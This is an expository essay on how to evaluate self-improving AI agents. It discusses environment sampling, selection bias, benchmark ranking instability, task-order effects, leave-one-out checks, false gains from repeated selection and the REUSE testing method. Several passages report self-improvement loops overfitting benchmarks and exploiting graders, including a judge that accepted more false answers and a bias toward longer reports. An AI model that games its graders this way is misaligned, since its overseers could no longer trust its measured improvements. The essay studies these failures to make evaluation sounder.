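Clark and Yarkoni wrote about testing claims, but a self-improving agent also learns from its environments, and a similar limit applies to learning. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, Baxter (2000) studied a learner that uses some problems to choose a general approach, then applies it to new ones. One of his examples is handwriting recognition. A step that straightens slightly rotated characters helps with every letter, so a system that discovers it while learning some letters will learn the others more easily. A better file viewer in an agent's scaffold might help in a similar way.

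Baxter's vocabulary clashes with the one used here. He calls a single problem, such as telling "A" from other letters, a task, and calls the population of such problems an environment. In the terms used here, his tasks are environments, and his examples are tasks. With that translation, his main theorem applies to a learner that sees $k$ environments, drawn at random from a population, and $n$ tasks from each. Its average performance on new environments will fall short of what it achieved on the old ones by at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, if

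$$k \geq \frac{256}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{8C}{\delta} \qquad\text{and}\qquad n \geq \frac{256}{k\,\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{8C_k}{\delta},$$

with $n$ also at least $64/\varepsilon^2$. The quantities $C$ and $C_k$ measure how many substantially different approaches the learner could have chosen.

The condition on $k$ doesn't contain $n$, so extra tasks can't make up for a shortage of environments. But the condition on $n$ has $k$ in the denominator, so a learner that sees more environments needs fewer tasks from each, as long as $\ln C_k$ grows more slowly than $k$. Baxter explains that the learner has to see enough problems to know what the population is like, and enough examples of each problem to know what that problem is like. A learner that sees only one problem will probably pick up an approach specific to it.

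The quantity $C$ also matters for self-improving agents. An agent that can rewrite all its own code has far more approaches to choose from than a system that can only adjust a few settings. On this account, the freer an agent is to change itself, the more environments it takes to ensure that a good score comes from an approach that works elsewhere.

The theorem's numbers are not a guide to how many environments a learner needs in practice. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, its guarantee requires at least 130,000 environments, however few approaches there are. But these conditions are sufficient in the worst case, and learners often do well with far fewer. In an experiment that Baxter cites, he and Bartlett used 400 Japanese characters, still many more than two, to train a measure of similarity between images, which they then used unchanged to learn 2,600 others.

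Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only average performance. Baxter notes that performance on some new problems can still be very bad, though the theorem limits how common such problems can be. For example, if the average error on new environments is at most 10%, no more than a fifth of them can have an error of 50% or higher.

### Environments that nobody drew at random

All of these calculations assume random sampling, but researchers almost never choose environments at random. SWE-bench and Polyglot, which Zhang and colleagues describe as "two popular benchmarks", are not a random sample of environments. The researchers had sensible reasons for adding Polyglot, including the chance to compare their agents with Aider's own assistant, which human developers had been testing on it for over a year.

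*Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), which describes a system in which agents share experience, follows the Darwin Gödel Machine's evaluation protocol and uses the same two benchmarks. This makes the two systems easier to compare, but the evidence would still come from only two environments even if ten more papers did the same. *Group-Evolving Agents* also treats 50 unseen Polyglot exercises as a "strict out-of-distribution test", but a system that has evolved on ten other Polyglot exercises is facing new tasks from a familiar environment.

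When the choice of environments is related to the size of the gain, the estimate acquires a bias. Let $b$ be the average environment effect among the environments that researchers tend to choose. The mean squared error of the estimated average gain is then

$$b^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2}{kn}.$$

More environments chosen in the same way reduce the second and third terms and leave $b^2$ untouched.

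Measuring $b$ is usually impossible because it requires results from the environments that nobody chose. In a rare case from economics, those results became available. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) studies a programme in which the company Opower mailed households letters comparing their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggesting ways to save. By February 2013, Opower had tested the letters in 111 randomised trials with 58 electric utilities and about 8.6 million households. The treatment was nearly identical everywhere, so the trials were close to a single test repeated at 111 sites.

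The letters cut electricity use by 1.31% on average in the first year, but the effect ranged from 0.50% to 2.63% across sites. The standard deviation across sites was 0.45 percentage points, while the typical standard error within a site was 0.18. Removing the variation due to sampling error leaves a $\tau$ of roughly 0.41 points. Even a trial with unlimited households at one randomly chosen site would typically miss the overall average by that much, or nearly a third of the average effect.

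Allcott then tested how well the first ten trials predicted the rest. Although those trials covered 508,295 households across the country, their average saving was 1.7%, compared with 1.26% at the next 101 sites. Two standard ways of adjusting for differences between households at the early and later sites gave predictions that were too high by 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points. Nationally, the error would have been worth $560 million to $920 million in a single year. One adjustment made the prediction worse because it raised the forecast to account for the greater use of electric heating at later sites, where the letters saved less.

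Bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If ten sites were drawn at random from the 111, with the same variation between sites, their average would be within about 0.3 points of the overall average 95% of the time. The early sites differed in ways that affected the result. Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas signed up sooner, and their customers responded more to the letters. Utilities also tended to begin with their heaviest users, who had the most to save. Many for-profit utilities, whose customers responded less, waited for evidence from others. Opower's founders started with personal contacts and cold calls, and approached 50 to 100 utilities to get their first ten. Nobody had to act dishonestly or unwisely to produce the bias, and Allcott points out that starting with the most responsive customers is a sensible use of limited capacity.

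In Allcott's formal account, extrapolating from one site to another requires assuming that the effect is the same at both, which in the model above means that $\tau$ is zero. With many sites, the chosen ones need only be typical on average, which random selection would ensure. Deliberately choosing varied sites can come close. Allcott's example is the RAND Health Insurance experiment, whose designers picked cities that differed in size and region.

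Benchmarks for self-improving agents also differ from other environments in ways that could affect the gain. The improvement loop needs a score after every round, so developers favour environments where a program can check the answer quickly and cheaply. An agent may well learn most from its failures in such environments, which would make $b$ positive. Zhang and colleagues also began with a simple agent so that improvement would be easy to see, and an agent that starts with better tools may gain less.

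The bias could also go the other way. Allcott notes that organisations willing to test a new programme may already have several good ones, which leaves less for the new one to achieve. Popular benchmarks could have the same problem if AI companies have already used up the easy gains by training their models heavily on similar tasks. The Opower trials don't show which effect is larger for agents, but they do show that a precise estimate from half a million households at ten sites can be about a third too high. The two benchmarks in the Darwin Gödel Machine's experiments offer much less protection against the same error.

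## How the choice of tasks changes the result

If gains differ from one environment to another, two research groups can test the same method carefully and reach opposite conclusions because they picked different tasks. Several groups have compared methods on enough tasks to show how large this effect can be.

### Re-ranking models on different tasks

The problem is older than self-improving agents. In *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), Dehghani, Tay and colleagues recalculated the rankings of ordinary machine-learning models on well-known benchmarks with some of the tasks left out. One of the benchmarks was SuperGLUE, which averages a model's scores on eight language-understanding tasks. They ranked 55 models on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks. Six different models came first, depending on the set, and there were almost 60 different orderings of the top three.

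The choice of tasks also changed the result in a comparison of 32 image-recognition models. The models were tested on 19 tasks in three categories: ordinary photographs, specialist images such as satellite pictures and medical scans, and artificial or structured scenes in which a model might have to count objects. A different model scored best in each category.

Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$, measures how closely two rankings agree. Ignoring ties, the chance that both rankings put a random pair of models in the same order is $(\tau + 1)/2$. The ranking on a single image task had an average $\tau$ of about 0.60 with the ranking on all 19, so the two rankings typically disagreed on about one pair in five. When Dehghani and colleagues compared seven learning algorithms on 46 Atari video games, the average $\tau$ was about 0.49, so the ranking on a single game typically disagreed with the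 overall ranking on about a quarter of the pairs.

A model can also rank first overall without coming first on any single task. On Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that process long inputs, four different models came first on the five tasks in the analysis. The overall winner was a different model that did fairly well on every task, so a group that ran only one of those tasks would not have picked it.

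Some of this instability comes from comparing many similar models. Most of the 55 language models were variants of one basic design, and when scores are close, a small change in the tasks can change the winner. A typical paper on self-improvement only compares one agent with its own earlier version. That result should be harder to overturn, but a different choice of tasks can still reverse it.

### Methods that help in one environment and harm in another

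In June 2026 the developers of RSEA (Recursive Self-Evolving Agent) compared seven methods on four benchmarks: ALFWorld (a simulated household), GAIA (questions for a general assistant), τ-bench (simulated customer service) and WebShop (a simulated shopping website). All seven methods used the same model with frozen weights. ReAct was a plain agent that alternates between reasoning and acting. The other six also improved the text that guides the agent, such as its notes, instructions or worked examples.

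One of these methods, Dynamic Cheatsheet, keeps a sheet of notes and revises it as the agent works.

| | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent (ReAct) | 64.6% | 0.43 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 70.7% | 0.14 |
| Change | +6.1 points | −0.29 |

The cheatsheet prevents about one failure in six on ALFWorld but cuts the agent's score by two-thirds on WebShop. Researchers who ran only one of these benchmarks would be right about whether the cheatsheet helps in that environment, but running more tasks of the same kind would not show them the opposite result in the other.

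The choice of benchmark also affects which method looks best. RSEA scored 69.3% on ALFWorld, 1.4 points below the cheatsheet. But RSEA tests each new version of its guidance on held-out tasks and discards the version if the score falls. It did not do significantly worse than the plain agent on any of the four benchmarks, so it presumably finished far ahead of the cheatsheet on WebShop. A developer who compared the two only on ALFWorld would choose the cheatsheet and see no sign of the risk on other tasks. A third method, Agent Workflow Memory, which stores step-by-step workflows from past tasks, did best on the tool-use tasks when the agent had a stronger model.

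RSEA's developers say its check is what makes repeated self-improvement safe. The check is a sensible precaution, but the evidence for this broader claim is success on four out of four benchmarks. Even if those four had been chosen at random, the earlier calculation for unbroken success would leave open the possibility that RSEA does harm in up to 53% of other environments.

Four benchmarks is still more than many papers use, partly because environments are expensive to build by hand. In *AutoEnv*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) had AI coding agents write them instead, at an average cost of $4.12 each. They started with 100 themes, got 65 working environments, and selected 36 of these, all small text-based worlds. The worlds differ in how they give rewards, how much the agent can see, and whether words keep their usual meanings. In some, poison restores health and water reduces it.

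The team then built eight learning methods by combining three choices, each with two options. A method rewrites either the agent's prompt or its code. It studies past attempts to learn either the environment's rules or the agent's mistakes. It then continues from either the highest-scoring version only or every version that offers the best score for its cost.

On six of the 36 environments, the best of the eight methods raised the average score by 8.0 points, from 35.0 to 43.0. On all 36, the best method raised it by only 3.0 points, from 39.4 to 42.4. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no fixed method scales to varied environments.

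The drop from 8 points to 3 overstates the effect of the environments, however, because the two experiments used different models and the larger one included only four of the eight methods. The best of those four had gained 5.8 points on the six environments, so the fairer comparison is between 5.8 and 3.0, though the difference in models still affects it. A graph in the paper shows the gain shrinking steadily as the number of environments grows, but it adds them in order from the largest gain to the smallest, so the line would slope downwards whatever the data.

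The results for individual environments are better evidence. The table shows the gains, in points, from two methods that both rewrite the prompt. The first analyzes the agent's mistakes and continues from all the versions with the best score for their cost. The second analyzes the environment's rules and continues only from the version with the highest score.

| Environment | Method that studies mistakes | Method that studies rules |
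|---|---|---|
| No. 1 | +9.5 | +14.3 |
| No. 19 | +0.2 | +2.8 |
| No. 21 | +10.0 | −10.0 |
| No. 24 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| No. 26 | +25.8 | 0.0 |
| No. 33 | +2.5 | +15.2 |
| Average | +8.0 | +3.7 |

The first method has the best average of all eight, and more than half of its total gain comes from environment 26. The second did better in three of the six environments. It also had the highest average of the four methods in the 36-environment experiment, though it ranked second among those four on the six environments. The individual figures are noisy because the dataset has only about ten levels per environment, so a single level may account for a 10-point change.

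Choosing the best of the four methods separately for each of the 36 environments would give an average of 47.8, which is 8.3 points above the starting agent. This supports the idea that different environments suit different methods. However, 47.8 is somewhat too high as a forecast, because choosing each winner after seeing the scores favors methods that scored well partly by luck.

Worlds that an AI system writes for a few dollars may not behave like the settings people care about. *EvoAgentBench* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead takes its tasks from four existing benchmarks, which cover web research, algorithmic programming, software repair (SWE-bench Verified) and professional knowledge work. It tests three self-improvement methods on 267 tasks after they have learned from 528 others. Memento looks up the most similar past case. ReasoningBank looks up written lessons drawn from its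 past attempts. GEPA improves a single prompt and uses it for every task.

The team ran each method with two scaffolds, OpenClaw and Nanobot, and three models in each of the four domains, which gives 24 results per method. GEPA did worse than the unimproved agent in 4 of the 24, ReasoningBank in 6 and Memento in 7. Many of these losses are small, and each score has a standard error of roughly 2 to 6 points, so some of the losses are surely noise.

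Others are too large for that. With the model Qwen3.5-27B, Memento cut the success rate on software repairs from 45.8% to 9.5% in the Nanobot scaffold but raised it on the same tasks from 42.3% to 45.2% in OpenClaw. A report on Memento that covered only one of these scaffolds would badly mislead users of the other. GEPA gained 17.3 and 20.2 points on software repairs with Gemma-4-31B, but it lost 12.3 points on knowledge work with Qwen3.5-27B in OpenClaw.

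The test was also designed to give the methods a good chance, because every test task shared at least one useful procedure, such as a way of searching or debugging, with a task in the training set. In a reference condition, Gao and colleagues used their own labels to give the agent lessons from the right group of tasks, and the agent improved in all 24 cases. The training tasks therefore did contain lessons that would have helped. Gao and colleagues attribute the failures to how the automatic methods extract lessons and match them to new tasks.

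### The same tasks in a different order

Many self-improving agents work through a sequence of tasks and write to a memory after each one, so their results can depend on which tasks they get and in what order. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two such methods, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, on three web-browsing benchmarks. WebArena has 812 tasks on sites such as an online shop, a map service and the code-hosting platform GitLab. VisualWebArena has 910 tasks that also involve images, and SCUBA has 267 usable tasks in software for managing customer relations.

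Earlier papers usually reported one run, with the tasks ordered by ID number. Ye and colleagues ran every setting three times with GPT-5-mini. On the two larger benchmarks, they also repeated the experiment with the tasks in two random orders.

The repeated runs showed that self-improvement often makes results less stable. Testing two memory methods against an agent without memory on the three benchmarks' 12 sections gave 24 comparisons. The standard deviation between runs was higher with memory in 17 of them, and more than 50% higher in 11. On WebArena's 180 GitLab tasks, the best and worst of three runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and by 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. Either gap is large enough for a single lucky run to look like a real improvement.

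A standard deviation from three runs is a rough estimate, so it would rise in some of the 24 comparisons by chance. If memory made no difference, it would rise in 17 or more of them about 3% of the time. That figure assumes the comparisons are independent, but they aren't fully independent because both methods share the same baseline runs. In further WebArena experiments with ReasoningBank, the standard deviation rose in 8 of 12 comparisons with GPT-5-mini, 7 of 12 with GPT-OSS-120B and 5 of 12 with Gemini-2.5-Pro. The evidence that memory increases the variation is therefore fairly weak for the last two models. But the variation was large for all three, with a gap of 13.2 points between the best and worst runs in one section.

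Memory can increase variation partly because it preserves early accidents. WebArena's map site sometimes failed to load a route, and in some runs the agent instead estimated the distance with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a globe. The estimate was occasionally good enough to pass. The agent then saved the method as a lesson, retrieved it for later tasks and saved it again. The earlier in a run the method entered memory, the more often the agent used it.

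Changing the task order affected the WebArena results more than adding the memory did. The table gives the average percentage of tasks the agent solved.

| | Agent Workflow Memory, WebArena | ReasoningBank, WebArena | Agent Workflow Memory, VisualWebArena | ReasoningBank, VisualWebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 54.8 | 54.8 | 54.9 | 54.9 |
| Default order | 54.1 | 56.3 | 54.5 | 55.6 |
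| First random order | 49.1 | 49.8 | 52.4 | 56.0 |
| Second random order | 49.8 | 50.7 | 52.9 | 56.4 |

ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points on WebArena when the tasks were in the default order, but lost 4.5 points on average when they were in random orders. Only the order of the 812 tasks differed; the model and the scoring were the same. The gain in the default order is also uncertain. A test on the three runs gave a p-value of 0.23, and with six runs per setting the gain was 1.4 points with a p-value of 0.07.

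Ye and colleagues think the default order helps because it runs roughly from easy to hard. In two of the three sequences they plotted, the agent without memory solved about 75% of the earliest tasks but fewer than 40% of those numbered above 150. Nobody seems to have planned this order. The people who wrote the tasks may have begun with easy ones, and later researchers kept the numbering.

Starting with easy tasks gives the agent successes to learn from. If it fails early, it may learn the wrong lesson and apply it to every later task. In one task, a user with jaw bruxism (teeth grinding) asked the agent to "show me something that could alleviate the problem". The intended answer was a mouth guard on the shopping site, but the agent gave medical advice and failed. It then saved a lesson about asking patients for more details before giving medical guidance, which is useless for online shopping.

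The researchers tried to prevent such mistakes by telling the part of the system that writes the memories how the benchmark had graded each task, which actions had failed and what the browser could not do. In the first random order, this raised ReasoningBank's score from 49.8% to 52.7%, still below the agent's 54.8% without memory. They do not know what causes the rest of the loss. Shuffling also changes which tasks come next to each other, so the easy-to-hard order may not explain the whole difference.

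The effect of order depends on the benchmark. On VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank kept its small gain in both random orders. On WebArena, two other models showed the same pattern as GPT-5-mini, though less strongly. With ReasoningBank, GPT-OSS-120B fell from 40.5% in the default order to 37.0% in a random one, compared with 40.6% without memory. Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from 51.0% to 48.0%, compared with 49.0% without memory.

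The gain also depends on the starting agent. ReasoningBank reported that its method raised Gemini-2.5-Pro's score on 684 WebArena tasks from 46.7% to 53.9%. Ye and colleagues used the same model in a different scaffold on all 812 tasks, and its score rose by only 2.0 points with the tasks in their default order. They suggest that methods like ReasoningBank help weak web agents more than strong ones.

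### When a few tasks are enough

There is also good evidence that a small set of tasks can rank agents reliably. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) tested whether a new agent has to attempt every task in a benchmark to be ranked against others. Ndzomga proposes keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved.

The reasoning comes from item response theory, which test designers use to choose exam questions. A question that everyone gets right or everyone gets wrong does not distinguish strong candidates from weak ones. If a candidate has probability $p$ of solving a task, the information the task provides about the candidate's ability is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This is largest when $p$ is 0.5, and it is still 84% of its maximum when $p$ is 0.3 or 0.7.

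The shortcut worked well on seven of the eight agent benchmarks. (The other, SciCode, had only four tasks of middling difficulty.) It removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks, and rankings on the remaining tasks had an average correlation of 0.94 with rankings on the full benchmarks (1 means identical order), with a low of 0.87. Random subsets of the same size were less reliable, and the worst had a correlation of 0.54. So the choice of tasks within a benchmark also affects the ranking, but a simple selection rule can largely preserve it.

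All of these tests use the ranking on the full benchmark as the target. If one kind of agent ranks higher on a full set of web-shopping tasks, a good subset will produce the same ranking at half the cost, but it can't show how the agents would rank on customer service tasks.

A ranking also leaves out the size of the gain. In the hardest of Ndzomga's tests, the subsets still ranked agents well but predicted their scores much less accurately, with the share of variation explained falling from 90% to 54%. A ranking that puts 90% of pairs in the right order can also be wrong about the closest pairs, and an agent and a slightly modified version of itself are likely to be close.

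A study that selected whole datasets provides stronger evidence for small samples. In *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, Gusev and Zaytsev (2026) chose from 112 datasets for classifying time series, which are sequences of measurements such as a heartbeat trace. They chose datasets by their measurable features, without looking at how any model had performed on them. One of their methods starts with the dataset furthest from the average, then repeatedly adds the one least like those already chosen. With their most successful method, the ranking of models on only five datasets had a correlation of 0.95 with the ranking on all 112.

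If five carefully chosen environments could stand in for many when testing self-improving agents, most of the worry about small samples would disappear. But careful selection worked less well on 30 datasets for recommender systems, where it was little better than choosing at random and the difference was usually not statistically significant. Gusev and Zaytsev could discover this only because they already had results on the full collections. To show that a few environments are enough for agents, someone would first have to run many agents in many environments, then find features that predict which environments behave alike. The 36 AutoEnv worlds are a start, but they are small and artificial. Agent tasks such as repairing software and serving customers also have much less in common than the 112 time-series datasets, which all pose the same kind of problem.

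### Leaving out one environment at a time

Researchers can check whether a conclusion depends on a single environment by recalculating the result several times, leaving out a different environment each time. This uses only scores they already have, whereas training an agent in some environments and testing it in another requires new runs.

With $k$ environments, equal weights and a gain of $g_j$ in environment $j$, the average gain without environment $i$ is

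$$\bar{g}_{(-i)} = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} g_j.$$

Removing task $i$ lowers a positive average gain to zero or below if the gain on that task, $g_i$, is at least as large as the sum of all the gains. In the earlier invented example, removing bug repair lowers agent A's average gain from 4 points to −2.5.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Write down the conclusion in a form that could be false, such as "the average gain is positive" or "this method has the highest average".
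2. Group the results by environment. Benchmarks that share an environment, such as SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, have to be left out together.
3. Recalculate the result without each environment in turn, keeping the averaging method and the weights of the others in the same proportion.
4. Report the highest and lowest results, and name any environment whose removal changes the conclusion.

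The table applies this to the EvoAgentBench results for Qwen3.5-27B. Each figure is a gain in points, averaged across both scaffolds. The leave-one-out figures are calculated from the published gains for each domain.

| Domain left out | Memento | ReasoningBank | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.4 | +3.6 | +1.2 |
| Web research | −3.8 | +4.5 | +0.4 |
| Algorithmic problems | −4.2 | +2.4 | 0.0 |
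| Software repairs | +2.5 | +4.6 | +1.2 |
| Knowledge work | −3.8 | +3.3 | +3.2 |

ReasoningBank helps this model whichever set of tasks is removed. Memento appears to harm it only when software repairs are included, and without them it has a gain of 2.5 points. It is fairer to say that Memento helped slightly in most cases and failed disastrously on software repairs in one scaffold. GEPA's gain disappears without the algorithmic problems. ReasoningBank has the highest average in every row, but its lead over GEPA in the last row is too small to be meaningful.

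ReasoningBank does less well on the same check. With the WebArena tasks in their default order, it gained 7.0 points on the shopping tasks and 5.4 on GitLab, but lost 6.2 on tasks that involve several sites. If we treat each section as an environment and weight it by its number of tasks, removing the shopping tasks reduces the overall gain from 1.5 points to about zero.

In the AutoEnv experiment on six environments, leaving out environment 26 cuts the top method's gain from 8.0 points to 4.4. The method that studies rules then ranks first by 0.03 points, which is practically a tie. The original top method still produces a gain, but the results no longer support the claim that it is the best of the eight.

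The check does not measure the effect of luck within an environment, so it works best alongside repeated runs and, for agents that learn as they go, runs with the tasks in different orders. Extra runs are not always expensive. A run through all 812 WebArena tasks cost Ye and colleagues about $25 without memory, and they expected memory to add little to that cost.

If a conclusion no longer holds when one environment is removed, researchers may be able to fix it by narrowing the claim and naming the environment responsible for the gain. A conclusion that holds after each removal could still depend on something that all the tested environments share. If every environment in a study involves coding, for example, removing them one at a time will never show how much the result depends on coding.

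The check is weak with only two environments. Removing one leaves a single gain, so the average stays positive whichever one is removed only if both gains are positive. Both of the Darwin Gödel Machine's final agents pass, since each scored higher than its starting agent on SWE-bench and Polyglot. Dynamic Cheatsheet would also have passed if its developers had tested it only on ALFWorld and one other benchmark where it happened to help.

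## What happens when the benchmark that guides the changes also serves as the evidence

The Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent scored 50% on the same tasks that the search had used to choose it. An agent can win such a search because it is better in general or because it happens to suit those tasks, and its score reflects both. A score from an environment that the search did not use is stronger evidence of general improvement, because the agent was not chosen for doing well there.

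### Overfitting to tasks and overfitting to an environment

A search can fit an agent too closely to a benchmark in two ways. In task overfitting, the agent does well on the benchmark's particular tasks through luck or changes that help only with those tasks. In environment overfitting, it adapts to the tools, format and scoring that all of the environment's tasks share.

For example, the best SWE-bench agent tries again if its edit touches only test files. The rule makes sense for any SWE-bench task because changing the tests can't fix the bug. But if a developer asked the same agent to write missing tests for a project, the rule could make it redo correct work. Fresh SWE-bench tasks would never reveal this problem, because the rule helps with those too.

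In the earlier model, an agent's measured gain is the sum of its average gain across environments, an environment effect and task noise. Suppose a search scores many candidates, and these three parts are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations of 3, 4 and 5 points. The first two figures are invented, and the third is about right for 100 pass-or-fail tasks. Each part's expected share of a high measured gain then equals its share of the total variance, which is 18% for the average gain across environments, 32% for the environment effect and 50% for task noise.

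A candidate that gains 20 points on the tasks used in the search would then be expected to gain 10 points on fresh tasks from the same environment, and only 3.6 points in a new environment drawn at random. Testing on fresh tasks from the same environment would remove the 10 points due to luck but leave the 6.4 points specific to that environment.

### A loop in which nothing improves

Chen and colleagues calculate how much apparent progress luck alone can produce. In their imaginary loop, the system scores a starting agent and $N$ proposed changes to it on a fixed set of tasks, and accepts a proposal whenever it beats the current best score. No proposal makes the agent better or worse, so the scores differ only by random error.

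If the errors are independent and come from the same continuous distribution, each of the first $i$ agents is equally likely to have the highest score so far. The $i$-th agent therefore sets a new record with probability $1/i$, and the expected number of accepted changes is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \cdots + \frac{1}{N+1}.$$

With 99 proposals, the final agent's score is the highest of 100 scores. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected apparent gain is 2.51 times the standard error of a single score, or about 4.2.

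An agent that solves half of 200 pass-or-fail tasks has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/200}$, or about 3.54 percentage points. The loop would seem to raise its score by 2.51 × 3.54, or about 8.9 points.

| Proposals | Expected accepted changes | Expected gain in standard errors | Expected gain on 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.9 | 1.98 | 7.0 points |
| 99 | 4.2 | 2.51 | 8.9 points |
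| 1,000 | 6.5 | 3.24 | 11.5 points |

The expected gain from luck depends on how many candidates the loop scores, so it is the same for ten rounds of ten candidates as for 100 rounds of one. It is also larger when there are fewer tasks. With 99 proposals and only 50 tasks, it would be nearly 18 points.

The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 new agents per run. For 80 proposals, the same calculation gives about 8.6 points on 200 tasks at a 50% success rate, so luck of this kind can't explain most of its 30-point gain on SWE-bench. Luck may explain more of the gain on Polyglot, where the calculation gives about 12 points for an agent that starts at 14% on 50 exercises. The agent's actual gain was about 10 points smaller on the 175 exercises outside the search than on those 50.

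### How real loops differ

The independence assumption is the least realistic part of the calculation. Candidates in a real loop attempt the same tasks and share most of their code, so they tend to succeed and fail together. If every pair of scores has the same error correlation $\rho$, the expected gain is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.75 would halve the gain from 8.9 points to about 4.4. The expected number of accepted changes would still be 4.2, because a uniform correlation shrinks the differences between scores without affecting which score is highest. Chen and colleagues note that with perfect correlation, the scores would all be equal and the loop would accept nothing.

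The apparent gain is also reduced because many real proposals make the agent worse, and because some loops accept a change only if it beats the current agent by a fixed margin. Ties reduce the gain too, and some proposals will tie with the current agent because scores on 200 tasks come in steps of half a percentage point.

A real improver can also raise benchmark scores more than luck would, because it learns from earlier results and can aim its changes at particular tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine's diagnosing model, for example, received hidden tests but had instructions to propose only general improvements. A loop whose improver wrote special rules for the tasks it had seen could produce a false gain well above 8.9 points. Chen and colleagues therefore treat their result as a reference point rather than a bound.

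They suggest measuring the false gain directly, by running the same loop with shuffled feedback or with proposals that cannot help. Developers can also score the starting and final agents on tasks that were not used to make any choice. In the imaginary loop, the expected gain on such tasks is zero. A safeguard like RSEA's check on new guidance does not replace this final test, because its tasks were used in choosing the agent.

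### Fresh tasks with the same grader

Testing on new tasks can give a misleading result even when the agent has not overfit to the original ones. Suppose a language model grades an agent's reports and gives long reports higher marks than they deserve. The loop will tend to keep changes that make reports longer. If the same model then grades reports on new topics, this bias will raise those scores too.

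Chen and colleagues describe this with a bias $b$, the amount by which the loop's grader systematically overrates an agent, and a number $\lambda$ for how much of that bias the final grader shares. If the final grader's other errors average out to zero, then

$$\text{expected measured gain} - \text{expected true gain} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[b_{\text{final}} - b_{\text{start}}].$$

For example, if the loop keeps four changes that each raise the bias by 2 points, and the final grader shares half of the bias, the measured gain will be 4 points too high on average. This is a form of environment overfitting because the grader is part of the environment.

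Changing the grading model may not help much. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their accuracy against a hidden answer key stayed the same. Judges from other model families also accepted false answers that this judge had learned to accept. A better check needs a grader whose errors are unrelated to those of the model judges, such as a program that tests the claimed property or a panel of experts whose agreement the researchers have measured.

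### REUSE and repeated tests on the same tasks

New tasks take a lot of work to produce, so most loops test every candidate on the same ones. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes REUSE, a method for reusing the same tasks that aims to make it at least 95% likely that every change the loop keeps during a run is a real improvement.

Standard statistical corrections account for comparing several candidates in a round and for testing over many rounds, but they assume that the candidates don't depend on the test tasks. A self-improvement loop violates this assumption because the improver uses earlier results on those tasks to design later candidates.

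REUSE compares a candidate with the current agent by a paired sign test, which uses only the tasks that exactly one of them solves. If the candidate is no better, it should solve at most half of those tasks on average. Suppose that on 200 tasks the candidate solves 19 that the current agent fails, and fails 5 that the current agent solves. If each of those 24 tasks were equally likely to go either way, the chance of the candidate solving at least 19 would be about 0.0033, which would normally count as strong evidence of improvement.

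REUSE shows the improver only whether the system accepted or rejected a candidate, not this result. This limits how far later candidates can depend on the test tasks. With one candidate per round, three rounds can produce only eight histories of acceptance and rejection. If the improver saw how many of 200 tasks each candidate solved, three rounds could produce 201³ histories, or about 8 million.

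For each possible history, the next candidate would be the same whichever tasks happened to be in the test set, once the improver's separate development data and random choices are fixed. An ordinary test of that candidate is therefore valid. REUSE divides a total error budget $\alpha$, usually 5%, among all the comparisons that could arise under all possible histories. In round $t$, after $p$ accepted changes and with $K$ candidates per round, each comparison gets

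$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}}.$$

The term $\binom{t-1}{p}$ counts the ways to place $p$ acceptances among the earlier rounds. The powers of $K$ account for which candidate won each time and the number of candidates in the current round. The remaining terms shrink fast enough to keep the total within $\alpha$ however long the run lasts.

In the experiments, half of each share went to the sign test and half to a lower bound on the size of the improvement. With one candidate per round, the sign test's limit is 0.00625 in the first round, so the candidate in the example would pass. In the fourth round, after two acceptances, the limit is about 0.000035, and a candidate must win at least 22 of the 24 tasks.

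Machine-learning competitions have a longer history of limiting feedback. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015) proposed a public leaderboard that updates only when an entry clearly improves on the previous best. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that this method can still overfit severely when the test set is small.

### The Covertype experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of forest on a plot of land from features such as elevation and soil. In each of 200 rounds, the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct proposed up to eight changes to a program that trains a classifier. They ran each method with 30 random seeds and used 50,000 examples that no method had seen to check whether each change really helped.

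The table shows the results when each loop made its decisions on 2,000 test examples. A false acceptance is an accepted change that did not improve accuracy on the 50,000 unseen examples. The last column is the difference between the final gain on the 2,000 examples and the gain on the unseen ones.

| Method | False acceptances | Gain on unseen examples | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | 89 of 429 (20.7%) | 6.72 points | 0.47 points |
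| Best of each round | 75 of 390 (19.2%) | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine style | 34 of 193 (17.6%) | 3.89 | 0.06 |
| PACE style | 4 of 193 (2.1%) | 6.45 | 0.31 |
| Bonferroni style | 0 of 38 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

The first three methods keep whichever candidate shows the largest gain, but differ in which earlier versions they build on. The PACE-style method tests each candidate at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests. The Bonferroni-style method divides the 5% equally among 1,600 possible comparisons. It also made no false acceptances, but it rejected so many useful changes that it improved much less. With 10,000 test examples, though, it gained 6.90 points, close to REUSE's 7.19.

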